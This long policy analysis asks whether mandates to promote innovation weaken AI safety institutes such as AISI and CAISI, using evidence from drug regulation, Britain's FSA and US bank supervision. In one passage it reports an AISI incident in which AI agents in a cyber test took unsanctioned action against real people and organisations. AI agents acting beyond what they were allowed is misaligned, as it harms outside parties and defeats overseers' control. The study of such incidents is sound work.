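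As evidence of a bias towards caution, the FDA's commissioner said that Congress had held countless hearings to criticise drug approvals, but that the agency could not find one in its history about a failure to approve a drug. Seidman also reports that one FDA official who distrusted drug companies could block heart and circulation drugs, and that the agency approved no new ones between 1968 and 1972.

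FDA managers, however, accepted that there was a delay and removed bottlenecks without a mandate to promote the drug industry. By 1974 Wardell was telling senators that the agency had improved markedly. *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies*, an article sympathetic to the critics, also credits new management in the division that reviewed heart drugs.

Later studies suggest that the right amount of caution depends on the product. The FDA normally accepts a 2.5% chance that a trial will make an ineffective drug look effective. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo weighed the harm of approving ineffective drugs against the harm of rejecting effective ones, given the burden of each disease. They found that the FDA should accept a 27.9% chance for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and had no effective therapy in their analysis. For less deadly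 conditions such as prostate cancer, they found 2.5% too lax. *Peltzman Revisited* estimates that the faster approval of vaccines in 2020 brought unprecedented net benefits. A general instruction to favour innovation would loosen every threshold, including those that are already too lax.

Where harm from AI is hard to trace, officials may also start with the opposite bias from drug regulators and give harm too little weight. If they give it half its proper weight, so that a = 0.5 and b = 1, their threshold is already 18% when it should be 10%, and an innovation mandate would raise it further.

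### When harm is irreversible

Kyle's French-speaking chatbot did little damage, and its developers could correct it. The threshold should be much lower when nobody can undo the harm. A company can withdraw a chatbot that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Brundage observes that in the worst case, human extinction, nobody would remain to deal with the consequences.

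Suppose officials can delay a release for further tests that are certain to reveal any danger, and the delay forfeits a tenth of the product's benefit, or 0.1. If the harm is irreversible, a dangerous release still does harm of 9. With equal weights, delay is worthwhile when the chance of danger exceeds 0.1 / (0.1 + 9), or about 1.1%. If the developer could withdraw the product after a tenth of the harm had occurred, the threshold would be 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9), or 10%.

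An innovation mandate that tripled the weight on lost benefit would raise the threshold for irreversible harm from 1.1% to 3.2%. Officials would then be accepting almost three times as much risk of a mistake they could never correct. Real tests are less reliable than the one assumed here, which makes delay less valuable, but a test that finds only some dangers can still be worth waiting for.

### When officials can only warn

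AISI and CAISI cannot block a release, so the rule applies to them only when they decide whether to warn someone. A false warning has a cost C, such as lost sales or slower adoption. A correct warning prevents the harm only if somebody acts on it, which happens with probability r. The institute should therefore warn when

p > bC / (bC + a·r·H)

If a false warning causes a loss of 0.1, half of all warnings lead to action and the weights are equal, the institute should warn once the chance of danger passes about 2%. That is far below the 10% at which a regulator should block the same product, because a mistaken warning does less harm than a mistaken block. With b = 3, the institute would not warn until the chance of danger passed about 6%.

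A private warning to the developer does almost no harm to the economy, so even an official devoted to growth should send it. An innovation mandate is more likely to discourage public warnings, which matter most when the developer has ignored a private one. Excessive caution is also less dangerous at an institute than at the FDA, because an institute cannot keep a useful product off the market. The argument that a mandate corrects excessive caution is therefore stronger for regulators such as the ICO, which can order a company to stop using personal data.

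## The case that powers, money and independence matter more than the mandate

People who hold the third view think an institute's inability to make developers act on its warnings matters far more than the wording of its mission.

Early British experience gives them some support, because a mission devoted to safety was not enough to get AISI access to all the models it wanted to test. In May 2024, nine months before AISI received its innovation mandate, three of the four leading developers had failed to give it the early access it had requested to their newest models, according to *Safety first?* (2024) by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on data and AI. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that a committee of MPs also found that AISI had been unable to test some models before release.

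The Ada Lovelace Institute argues that a safety institute without powers relies on developers' goodwill at every stage. The developer decides whether testers see a model, which version they see and how closely they can examine it. In 2024 testers could usually only send the model prompts, without seeing the data behind it. The developer also decides whether to release a model despite bad test results. The Ada Lovelace Institute therefore wanted Parliament to let AISI compel access and block dangerous models, and called testing meaningless without such powers.

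Voluntary cooperation can work. Before the release of GPT-5 in 2025, AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* reports that all were fixed in time. It is more likely to fail when a fix is expensive or the developer disputes the finding.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that CAISI has the right expertise but that nobody in the US federal government or at the AI companies has to listen to it. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, told Transformer that a bill to write the center's role into law and modestly raise its budget would let it do its current work "a little bit better". Real control would take more than such a bill, and *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) concluded that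 a robust system for tracking and licensing frontier models would almost certainly require new legislation.

Bullock (2026) recommends that governments avoid over-regulation in the short term while building the capacity to regulate much more advanced systems. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that this capacity will take years to build, so governments can't wait until they need it. The Ada Lovelace Institute, by contrast, would give AISI a veto now. In both positions, an institute's capacity and authority matter more than its mission statement.

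### How the six factors work

Testing leads to a fix only if four things happen. Testers get access to the model, they find the danger, they report it, and somebody acts. Call the probabilities of these steps q, d, s and r, each assuming that the earlier steps succeeded. The chance that testing fixes a given danger is then

q·d·s·r

| Situation | Access (q) | Detection (d) | Reporting (s) | Action (r) | Chance of a fix |
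|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 18% |
| Officials grow more reluctant to report | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 16% |
| Developers withhold half the models | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 9% |
| The institute can usually compel a fix | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 32% |

The numbers are invented, and an innovation mandate could do more damage than the second row implies. But the probabilities are multiplied together, so if any of them is zero, even the most determined institute achieves nothing.

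Legal authority affects whether a government can get access to AI models and act against them. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, the US government used export-control law, which carries criminal penalties, to force Anthropic to take a model offline in 2026. CAISI had apparently tested the model days earlier, but the publication Transformer found that CAISI's evaluations seemed to have had little influence on the outcome. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent department, formally made the decision after a struggle among the president's advisers. The episode shows how much a legal power can do, but not that officials used it wisely. That power also doesn't give the government a general right to inspect models. According to Lawfare, a publication on national security law, the president probably can't force AI companies into a review system.

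Budget and technical staff mainly affect detection. Money pays for computing power and for engineers who could earn more at an AI developer. The Ada Lovelace Institute estimated that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year. But skilled staff cannot make up for missing authority. Transformer describes CAISI's small team as having some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, and CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended.

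**Guaranteed access** means access that a developer can't withdraw, which AISI does not have. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until US agencies had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, saying the model was available only to some US organisations. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI regained access after 17 days.

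A British statute would only partly solve this problem. As the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out, most developers of the most advanced models are headquartered in the United States or China, beyond the UK's jurisdiction. Parliament could make access a condition of doing business in Britain, as the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed, but that would give the UK little power over models that developers don't offer there.

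A director without **job security** has a reason to delay or soften a report that ministers won't like. The White House removed one CAISI director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer says people attributed this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, his former employer, so it wasn't a punishment for a finding, but it showed his successors how easily they could lose the job. A legislature can protect the director with a fixed term and limited grounds for dismissal, but that protection has become less dependable in the United States, where recent Supreme Court decisions have constrained the independence of federal agencies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026).

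**Freedom to publish** affects both reporting and action, since a developer finds it harder to ignore a warning that its customers have read. When the AI Security Institute was still called the AI Safety Institute, it said it aimed to publish only a selection of its results and would restrict proprietary, sensitive or national security information. These exceptions are reasonable, but the institute has little freedom if a minister can decide that an embarrassing result is "sensitive". The institute has been willing to publish an embarrassing report about its own work, on an incident in which AI agents in one of its cyber tests took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It may find it harder to criticise a company whose cooperation it needs.

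### Why bodies with similar mandates can differ

AISI and CAISI both received innovation mandates in 2025, but by autumn 2026 AISI was still publishing its findings, while CAISI had stopped. On the third view, the difference comes from their circumstances. AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer, and better connections in government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. A developer that ignores AISI therefore risks annoying people with power, which partly makes up for the institute's lack of authority. This influence could disappear with a change of staff or prime minister.

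The comparison is at most suggestive, because the two mandates were not identical and the governments differed in many other ways. CAISI, for example, was also told to resist foreign regulation of American technology. Herbie Bradley, who helped to set up AISI, told CEPA that the institute succeeded because of early political will, freedom to operate, funding and talent. None of these is a mandate, but political will could have produced the other three.

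### Whether the mandate causes the other factors

Critics of innovation mandates can use this point against the third view. A government that mainly wants to promote AI can appoint a friendly director, keep the budget small, decline to seek new powers and stop inconvenient reports. These would look like separate causes of weak oversight, but they would all result from the wish to promote AI. For example, in a social media post quoted by the law firm Haug Partners, the White House said it was not overseeing all new models because that would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

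If such a government lowered each of the four probabilities in the first row of the table by just a tenth, the chance of a fix would fall by about a third, from 18% to 12%. Researchers who looked only at access or only at staffing would miss most of the damage.

The mandate might cause these changes, for example because ministers cite it when they choose a director or cut a budget. Or it might only reflect a policy that would have produced the same changes without it. Repealing the mandate would help in the first case, but in the second, ministers would go on choosing directors and setting budgets as before.

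Defenders of the third view reply that researchers can separate the mandate's effect from those of other factors when one changes and the others don't. AISI lost access to some models in September 2026 and regained it in October, while its mandate stayed the same. A request from a foreign government caused this, so the British mandate can't explain it. CAISI's publications offer a weaker case. In June 2026, a year after giving the center an innovation mandate, the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments, so the mandate didn't end publication immediately. It may have had a delayed effect, though, and the administration's wider policy had also changed by then.

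Some evidence counts against this view. After CAISI received its innovation mandate, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to early testing, which gave it access to all five major US developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. AISI's access also improved, and in August 2026 Britain's AI minister said the institute could test almost every frontier model from major Western companies, according to International Business Times UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow If Tech Giants Fail*. The mandates may have reassured developers, but models had also become much better at hacking, which gave companies their own reasons to want government testing.

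To isolate the effect of a mandate, researchers need a case in which the mandate changes and everything else stays the same. AISI's change in February 2025 comes closer than CAISI's, because the same government was in power before and after and the institute had no legal powers to lose. But ministers announced the narrower range of subjects along with the new mission.

### What each view predicts

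The three views make different predictions about what outsiders should see.

| Observation | Promotion weakens protection | Promotion strengthens protection | Powers, money and independence matter more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of risks tested | Narrows after the mandate arrives, especially for risks that could hold up sales | Stays the same or widens as developers share more | Follows staff, money and access, whatever the mandate |
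| Number and candour of published findings | Fewer reports, with milder criticism of products the government promotes | More reports, with frank criticism because public trust depends on it | Depends on who can stop publication |
| Enforcement cases | Fewer cases or lighter remedies, even if powers and budget stay the same | Fewer trivial cases, but serious ones continue and firms fix problems sooner | Rise and fall with powers and budget; evaluation institutes bring none |
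| Domestic and foreign firms | Domestic firms get gentler treatment | Both face the same tests, because a biased test would not build trust | Firms face more scrutiny where the body has access or legal reach |
| Splitting promotion from protection | Protection improves even without new powers or money | Protection suffers as testers lose access and expertise | Little changes unless the protective body gains powers, money or independence |

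Some of these observations have more than one possible explanation. For example, an American institute may publish more criticism of Chinese models than of American ones because it favours domestic firms, or because many leading Chinese models are free to download, so testers can examine them and publish the results without risking a developer's cooperation. A fairer comparison would use American models that are also free to download.

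The table raises three key questions. One is whether a mandate to promote innovation makes supervisors lenient even when they have the power and money to be strict. Evidence from AISI and CAISI can't settle this, because they have never had such powers. Financial regulators can provide better evidence. If they go easier on firms after receiving a growth objective, with their powers and budgets unchanged, that would be strong evidence against the third view.

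The disagreement also depends on whether the changes of 2025 altered the institutes' work or only how it was described. Kyle told Parliament that AISI's new name reflected priorities its team had "always focused on" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). If he was right, the institute's tests from before and after February 2025 should cover much the same risks, and critics would have to look for harm in how it reported the results.

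The last question is whether separating promotion from protection helps. A split often also brings a new budget, director and legal powers, any of which could improve oversight on its own. The most informative cases are therefore splits that changed little else and agencies that gained powers or money while keeping both tasks.

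## What financial regulation shows about promotion and protection

Unlike AISI or CAISI, a financial supervisor can fine a firm, restrict its business or take away its licence, so finance is a good place to see how promoting an industry affects officials with real powers. The best-known example is Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA), which supervised banks, insurers and investment firms until 2013. Its main statute, the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, gave it objectives such as protecting consumers and maintaining confidence in the markets. Section 2(3) also required it to have regard to seven matters, including "the desirability of facilitating innovation in connection with regulated activities" and "the desirability of maintaining the competitive position of the United Kingdom".

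### "Light touch" supervision

Politicians used the phrase "light touch" more than the FSA did, according to *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011), the FSA's inquiry into a collapse that cost the government £45.5 billion in new capital. In May 2005 Gordon Brown, then the finance minister, promised "not just a light touch but a limited touch". That month the prime minister, Tony Blair, complained in a speech that the FSA's supervision was heavy-handed and was impeding innovation and business expansion.

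The FSA's chairman, Callum McCarthy, wrote to Blair to correct him. To show that the FSA was proportionate, he pointed out that only six people supervised HSBC, one of the world's largest banks, and that American regulators used many times more staff on banks of similar size. The FSA's board saw a copy of the letter and didn't object.

Under this approach, supervisors assessed a large bank about every two years, gave it a list of problems and relied heavily on its managers to fix them. In 2006 the FSA added a "regulatory dividend". Firms that were well run and dealt openly with the FSA could expect less frequent assessments, and perhaps permission to hold less capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses.

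The Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) received the dividend in 2006 and 2007. Its relationship with its supervisors had improved, and the number of issues on its list had fallen from 42 in 2005 to 16 in 2007. In 2007 it also led a group of banks that bought the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, relying on information that filled "two lever arch folders and a CD", and a year later RBS could no longer fund itself.

RBS's supervisors at the Financial Services Authority (FSA) had noticed some of the danger. In 2005 they considered capping the bank's commercial lending, but decided that growth targets were a matter for its board. They also sent a draft of that year's assessment to RBS's chief executive before it went to the board, and he asked for changes. The FSA's reviewers later concluded that the supervisors should have refused two of them. One may have weakened a warning about how the bank managed risk in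 its corporate lending, and the other may have hidden from the board that the FSA had not always found the bank's executives constructive.

### How the FSA explained its failures

The FSA's explanation for its supervisory failings changed over three years. After depositors ran on the mortgage lender Northern Rock in September 2007, the FSA's internal auditors first blamed poor execution. Supervisors had not followed up rigorously on weaknesses in the bank's business model, and their managers had not checked their work properly, according to 4NI's *FSA Admits 'Failings' Over Northern Rock* (2008). Supervisors had held only eight regular supervisory meetings with the bank in more than two and a half years.

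The FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, admitted that its supervision of Northern Rock had been unacceptable, but said it was "impossible to judge" whether better work would have changed the outcome (Langton, 2008, *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse*). The FSA's board still backed its underlying philosophy. The board reiterated that a firm's own directors and managers are mainly responsible for its soundness, according to the press release reproduced in Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority moves to enhance supervision*.

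That diagnosis did not fit RBS. The bank's supervisors at the FSA held 511 meetings with it between 2005 and its failure, 119 of them regularly scheduled, and with one exception they did what their managers expected. In March 2009 the Turner Review, by the FSA's new chairman, Adair Turner, found fault with the approach itself. The FSA agreed in 2011, writing that its senior managers had made serious mistakes about priorities and staffing. It said that most experts at the time wrongly believed the financial system was stable, and that politicians pressed for a light touch to keep London competitive. The FSA thought that if the managers had proposed stricter supervision before the summer of 2007, they would almost certainly have faced complaints that they were harming London's competitiveness.

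An agency explaining its own failure has reason to put some of the blame elsewhere. Euromoney's *FSA exonerates RBS executives and itself* mocked the idea that the FSA's staff had performed honestly and competently "in implementing a lousy regulatory system". The finding also suited the new government, and Mark Hoban, a Conservative minister, used it to attack the Labour politicians who had been in charge (*Statement by the Financial Secretary to the Treasury*).

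The speeches and McCarthy's letter date from before the crisis, though, so the FSA did not invent the pressure afterwards. Its effect is harder to judge. The FSA's leaders never proposed tougher supervision of banks before the crisis, so nobody can say whether ministers would have stopped them.

### What happened to the clause

The FSA's duty to have regard to innovation and competitiveness probably mattered less than what ministers said. The duty remained law while the FSA became much stricter. The team supervising RBS grew from the equivalent of four and a half people in October 2007 to 23 by June 2011. The FSA also demanded more capital from banks, and its fines more than trebled in three years.

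So the clause didn't force the FSA to be lenient. It may still have done some harm before the crisis, because it made Britain's competitiveness a legitimate part of the FSA's work. Officials who wanted to resist Blair's complaint could not reply that competitiveness was outside their remit.

Parliament removed the clause through the *Financial Services Act 2012*, which became law that December. The Act replaced the FSA with the Prudential Regulation Authority, which oversees the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees the treatment of customers and the conduct of markets. Innovation kept a smaller place in the law, which allowed the FCA to consider "how far competition is encouraging innovation" when promoting competition. The UK government justified the reform by saying that the FSA's responsibilities had been too broad for it to focus enough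 on whether firms were stable, that the Bank of England had lacked the tools to protect financial stability, and that nobody had been responsible for monitoring the link between the stability of firms and that of the whole system.

The Act changed the structure, the objectives and the clause together, so later improvements in supervision can't be attributed to the clause's removal. A growth objective returned in 2023, but only as a secondary one. According to the FCA's *Secondary international competitiveness growth objective statement*, it does not apply to decisions about individual firms or enforcement.

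### The same banks under two supervisors

American banking comes close to a direct comparison between supervisors who cared about growth and supervisors who didn't, working on the same banks at the same time. British history has no such comparison. US states license many banks and share the job of examining them with a federal agency, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). After a 1994 law cut duplicate inspections, most of these banks alternated between federal and state examinations, with one every 12 or 18 months.

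*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2014) used this rotation as a natural experiment. Comparing two supervisors is ordinarily misleading because weak banks may seek out the more lenient one. But the schedule determined which supervisor examined a bank next, so there was no reason for federal examinations to coincide systematically with periods when a bank was in worse condition. Each bank could therefore be compared with itself under the two supervisors.

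Examiners give each bank a rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The rating covers capital, loan quality, management, earnings, access to cash and exposure to market movements. The main sample included 45,102 examinations of 6,626 banks between 1996 and 2010. Most of the banks were small, and all had a rating of 1 or 2 at their previous examination, because weaker banks left the rotation. Amit Seru, one of the economists, said the results held when the sample included worse-rated banks (American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*).

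Federal examiners rated the same bank 0.095 points worse than state examiners did, on average. This is roughly equivalent to rating one bank in ten a full point worse and agreeing about the rest. Federal examiners made 62% of all downgrades and 69% of downgrades to 3 or worse, but only 45% of upgrades. The gap in ratings was widest for management quality, where examiners have to rely most on judgement.

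The true difference may be larger, because Agarwal and colleagues found signs that banks tidied up their accounts in the two quarters before federal examiners arrived. Under federal supervision, banks also reported slightly more bad loans and held slightly more capital. Their lending did not grow more slowly, so there was no sign, at least in the short run, that stricter supervision deprived local businesses of credit.

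### Whether the leniency did harm

Federal examiners could have been too strict, so the economists looked at what happened to the banks later. The gap between federal and state ratings was wider in states where more banks failed, and where the FDIC had to sell failed banks' assets at a larger discount. A bank whose past gap was one standard deviation wider was 40% more likely to become a "problem bank".

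These results have weaknesses. A problem bank is one that supervisors rate 4 or 5, so the supervisors whose strictness is in question helped produce the outcome. Bank failures don't have this defect, but their link with the gap disappeared when the economists included problem banks, asset discounts and the repayment of bailout money in the same calculation. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the best number of troubled banks is not zero, because a healthy economy needs some risk-taking. In the abstract of their 2013 manuscript they wrote that inconsistency harms regulation, but in the published abstract they wrote only that it may (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014, *Inconsistent Regulators*).

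The introduction of the rotation provides a separate test. Many state-licensed banks went from having federal oversight at every examination to having it at every other one. Their ratings then improved by about 0.08 points and they reported fewer bad loans, compared with similar national banks and thrifts (savings banks that specialise in home loans), which had no such change. The most likely explanation is that supervision became softer, since less frequent federal oversight is unlikely to have made the banks sounder.

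### Why state examiners were more lenient

The economists then asked which circumstances widened the gap. For each circumstance, the table gives the effect of a one-standard-deviation change, if they estimated it.

| Circumstance | Effect on the gap between federal and state ratings |
|---|---|
| Higher unemployment in the state | About half as wide again |
| Slower growth in the state's house prices | About a fifth wider |
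| Larger bank | About a third wider |
| More examiners who later found jobs in finance | About a quarter narrower |
| Less spending on training examiners | About a tenth wider, a weak result |
| More examiners per bank, or a bigger budget for the assets supervised | No clear effect |
| More official corruption or weaker integrity laws in the state | No clear effect |

Agarwal and colleagues found that unemployment mattered most. They conclude that state examiners went easier on banks in hard times to protect local jobs and lending, although banks most need close supervision when the economy is weak. They could not observe motives, and federal examiners may have become tougher in states with high unemployment while state examiners stayed the same. Even then, the two groups would have reacted differently to the same downturn, and state officials had more reason to worry about the local consequences.

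Examiners in the most lenient states moved into finance less often than those elsewhere, which counts against one common account of capture, that examiners go easy on banks in the hope of being hired. The economists suggest that better examiners find it easier to get such jobs. This supports the earlier point that an AI tester who wants to work for a developer may have good reason to be rigorous. The 2012 version of *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues) named industry capture as a possible cause, but the later version found no support for corruption.

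The rotation study is the strongest evidence in finance that a concern for growth weakens protection. It is also evidence against the view that powers and money matter more, because both sets of examiners applied identical rules and the size of a state's supervisory budget had no clear effect. Resources still mattered somewhat, since training and experience seemed to help. However, the study did not test a formal innovation mandate. The state officials seem to have cared about the local economy because of whom they answered to, and a government could presumably create the same bias without writing it into law.

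### A supervisor that could lose its firms

State banking departments charge banks for examinations in proportion to the banks' assets, while the Federal Reserve and the FDIC don't charge for them. These fees could explain some of the state departments' leniency towards large banks. But large banks also employ more people and are harder to understand, which could explain it too, and Agarwal and colleagues could not separate these explanations.

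The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), a federal agency, faced a stronger version of the same temptation. It was funded by fees from the thrifts it supervised, and a company could move into or out of its supervision by changing its type of licence. Countrywide Financial, a large mortgage lender, moved to the OTS in 2007 after one of its existing supervisors began scrutinising its property valuations more closely and another criticised a risky type of mortgage it sold.

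The OTS also supervised Washington Mutual, a thrift with about $300 billion in assets whose collapse in September 2008 was the largest bank failure in US history. A congressional investigation blamed the collapse largely on delays in corrective action that resulted from inconsistent oversight by the OTS and the FDIC. In 2010 Congress voted to abolish the OTS, and most of its work passed to the supervisor of national banks.

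The danger at the OTS came from combining fee funding with firms' freedom to switch supervisors. A supervisor that angered a large thrift could lose both the firm's fees and its authority over the firm. Fees alone are a poor explanation, because the supervisor of national banks was also funded by fees, and research on other industries has found little systematic evidence that fees lead to capture.

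These two cases don't prove that the OTS was generally more lenient than its rivals. When Agarwal and colleagues extended their analysis to all US banks and followed the same banks as they changed supervisors, they could not distinguish the OTS's ratings from state regulators' ratings. They drew no conclusion from this, because banks had chosen the OTS and there was no rotation of supervisors to correct for that choice.

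### Moving consumer protection to a new bureau

The 2010 law that abolished the OTS also created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Until then, the agencies that kept banks sound had also enforced most of the rules that protected banks' customers. Both tasks are protective, but they can conflict in the same way as promotion and protection. A fee that overcharges customers raises a bank's profits, which help keep it sound. Congress therefore gave the new bureau the main responsibility for consumer rules and for examining the largest banks' compliance with them.

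*Financial Regulatory Agency Behavior* (2024) uses US bank supervisors' annual reports from the 1960s to 2006 to trace how much priority they gave consumer protection. Judging by their internal organisation and how often they examined banks for compliance, the supervisors first resisted the task, then accepted it in the 1970s. They dismantled part of their consumer protection work during the deregulation and bank failures of the 1980s, rebuilt it briefly in the early 1990s, and let it weaken again before the mortgage crisis. The study attributes these changes to the agencies' history, to politics and to financial crises, and disputes that the agencies' structure was decisive.

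The FSA, by contrast, gave too little attention to whether banks were sound. After a series of scandals over the sale of pensions and mortgages, it concentrated on whether firms treated customers fairly. Only one of the 61 major topics that its board discussed between January 2006 and July 2007 concerned the soundness of banks. This fits Biber's argument that agencies neglect the task whose results are hardest to see, since in calm years an angry customer is easier to notice than a bank that may fail in the next crisis.

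The FSA's uneven attention also weakens the case against the competitiveness clause. Much of the effort that bank safety lacked had gone to consumer protection, which could have happened without any official favouring industry.

### Other explanations for the banking crisis

Many people who had no duty to promote London made the same mistake as the FSA. Regulators and central bankers around the world had agreed on capital rules that proved far too weak, and most experts thought complex new financial products had made the system safer. In April 2007 the National Audit Office, which audits British public bodies for Parliament, gave the FSA a favourable review. FSA board members later told the agency's reviewers that they had shared the general confidence in the financial system. If they sincerely believed banks were safe, they would probably have supervised them lightly whatever the FSA's statute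 said.

But this belief and the political pressure reinforced each other. Ministers and banks found it convenient to think that innovation reduced risk, because London could then have more of both innovation and safety. An official who agreed would not have felt any conflict between the FSA's duties, so nobody had to ask them to put growth first.

Thin staffing was part of the problem. A handful of people could not examine a bank with 226,400 employees in more than 50 countries, especially while new international capital rules took up much of the FSA specialists' time. But the pressure for a light touch gave the FSA a reason to keep its teams small. McCarthy had cited the small team at HSBC as proof that the FSA was not heavy-handed.

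International comparisons make both the FSA's clause on national competitiveness and its staffing look less decisive. The United States also had a banking crisis, although it assigned far more supervisors to its largest banks and had no equivalent clause. Spain's savings banks got into serious trouble too.

A wish to protect domestic firms may still have done harm. Agarwal and colleagues note that the European crisis damaged the reputation of national supervisors, who had seemed unwilling to act promptly against their own banks. The American rotation suggests the same problem. Crises in countries without a competitiveness clause are good evidence that a crisis doesn't require one, but they are little help in judging whether officials were promoting their own industry anyway.

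### What carries over to AI

The FSA's experience applies most directly to regulators such as the ICO and Ofcom, which also have powers over firms and duties to have regard to innovation. The FSA had ample power to demand more from RBS and mostly chose not to use it, so new powers for an AI body may achieve little if its leaders think strictness is unwelcome. Legal independence was not enough protection either. Ministers could not direct the FSA's decisions about individual banks, but two speeches in May 2005 led its chairman to boast about how few supervisors he had.

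AI regulators' correspondence with ministers may therefore be a more useful warning sign than the clause in the statute. A regulator that starts to cite its few investigations or small staff as an achievement is in much the same position as the FSA in 2005.

Evaluation institutes differ more from financial supervisors, because they have no powers that they could fail to use. But they are vulnerable much as the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) was, since a developer that dislikes their conduct can withhold its models. They are worse off in one respect, because a thrift that left the OTS had to accept another supervisor, while a developer that refuses voluntary testing may face no government tester.

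Supporters of innovation mandates favour a bargain in which officials help firms and firms are more open in return. The regulatory dividend shows a risk in that bargain. RBS did become more cooperative, and the FSA took this partly as a sign that the bank needed less supervision. Cooperation may have improved the information the FSA received, but it didn't make the bank's loans or its takeover any safer. An AI safety institute that rewarded open developers with lighter testing would risk the same mistake of treating a developer's cooperation as evidence that its model is safer.

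AI officials also have far fewer chances to discover their mistakes. A bank supervisor can compare thousands of past ratings with the banks that later failed and the money they lost. AISI and CAISI have no comparable record of harms to check their test results against, particularly for biological weapons and other rare dangers. The financial consensus before 2008 was badly wrong despite decades of data, so AI officials, who have hardly any data, have more reason to distrust a comforting belief about AI.

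Financial regulators also keep correcting their supervision after very costly crises. The FSA rebuilt its bank teams after Northern Rock and RBS, and US agencies paid more attention to consumers at some times than at others. Governments can't rely on crises to correct AI regulation if the first serious failure might be irreversible. They may also see no reason to change course if only the testers know about a long run of near misses.

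The concern for local jobs probably carries over to AI, though its effect will depend on where developers are based. CAISI tests companies that employ many Americans and attract heavy investment, so it is in a similar position to a state examiner. AISI has less domestic industry to protect when it tests an American model, but British ministers still want the developer to invest in Britain. If the banking result holds for AI, both institutes should be most tempted to soften their findings when their national economies are weak and AI investment is one of the few sources of growth.

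Researchers could test this by copying the rotation's design. Two institutes would examine the same models, grade them on the same scale and record their grades before the developer or either government saw them. Differences in access and expertise would complicate the comparison, as differences in training did in the bank comparison. The institutes would also need to keep their drafts, because the FSA's reviewers learned what RBS's chief executive had changed in a letter only by comparing its versions.

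## What comparisons across US agencies show about mixed mandates

Christopher Carrigan's doctoral dissertation, *Structured to Fail?* (2012), compared the performance of 144 US federal agencies and found that those combining regulation with other work performed worse on average. Carrigan then studied the Minerals Management Service (MMS), which regulated offshore drilling at the time of the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill. He concluded that its mix of roles did not by itself explain what went wrong at the MMS.

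### How mixed agencies scored

The data come from the Program Assessment Rating Tool, which the White House budget office under President George W. Bush used from 2002 to 2008. The office's examiners worked with agencies to rate almost every federal programme on its design, planning, management and results. Carrigan used only the results score, which measured from 0 to 100 how far a programme had met its own goals. He averaged the scores of 1,062 programmes by agency, giving more weight to programmes that spent more.

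The budget office also recorded each programme's type, such as regulation, grants, loans or research. Carrigan classed an agency as mixed if it ran at least one regulatory programme and at least one of another type.

| Type of agency | Number of agencies | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation only | 11 | 63.3 | 20.2 |
| No regulation | 95 | 56.2 | 20.3 |
| Mixed | 38 | 47.9 | 18.6 |

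Mixed agencies scored 9.0 points lower than the other two groups combined. The standard error was 3.75, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but its true size could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 16 points. The estimated gap was 9.5 points after Carrigan accounted for agencies' funding and political leaning, and about the same when he compared agencies within the same department.

The comparison with agencies that only regulate is more relevant to deciding whether to give a regulator a second mandate. That gap is wider, at 15.4 points, but there are only 11 such agencies. Based on a rough calculation from Carrigan's averages and standard deviations, the plausible range is about 1 to 30 points.

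These figures give some support to the view that promotion weakens protection, but the evidence is indirect because most non-regulatory government work isn't promotion. For example, an agency that regulates one industry and gives grants to people in another counts as mixed, even though it has no mandate to help the companies it regulates.

The scores also varied widely within each group, and the best mixed agency scored 86.8. An agency's mix of work, its funding and its political leaning together explained only 11% of the variation. When Carrigan replaced political leaning with the agency's parent department, the share explained roughly tripled, even after the standard correction for the extra variables. Departments differ in their leaders, policy fields and the groups that lobby them, so this fits the view that an agency's circumstances matter more than its mandate. Funding had no clear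 effect, which fits that view less well, although an agency with a large budget may also have more work to do.

### Whether regulation suffers more than other work

Mixed agencies' regulatory programmes scored almost the same as their other programmes, 49.0 against 48.2. Carrigan took this as evidence against the popular account that such agencies sacrifice regulation for their other work, since neglected regulatory programmes should have scored lower.

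Regulatory programmes in mixed agencies scored about 14 points below those in agencies that only regulate, while their other programmes scored about 8 points below those in agencies that don't regulate. Because so few agencies only regulate, the difference between 14 and 8 could easily be chance. The scores suggest that combining the two kinds of work harms both, with little sign that one gains at the other's expense. They also count against the idea that the two kinds of work usually strengthen each other.

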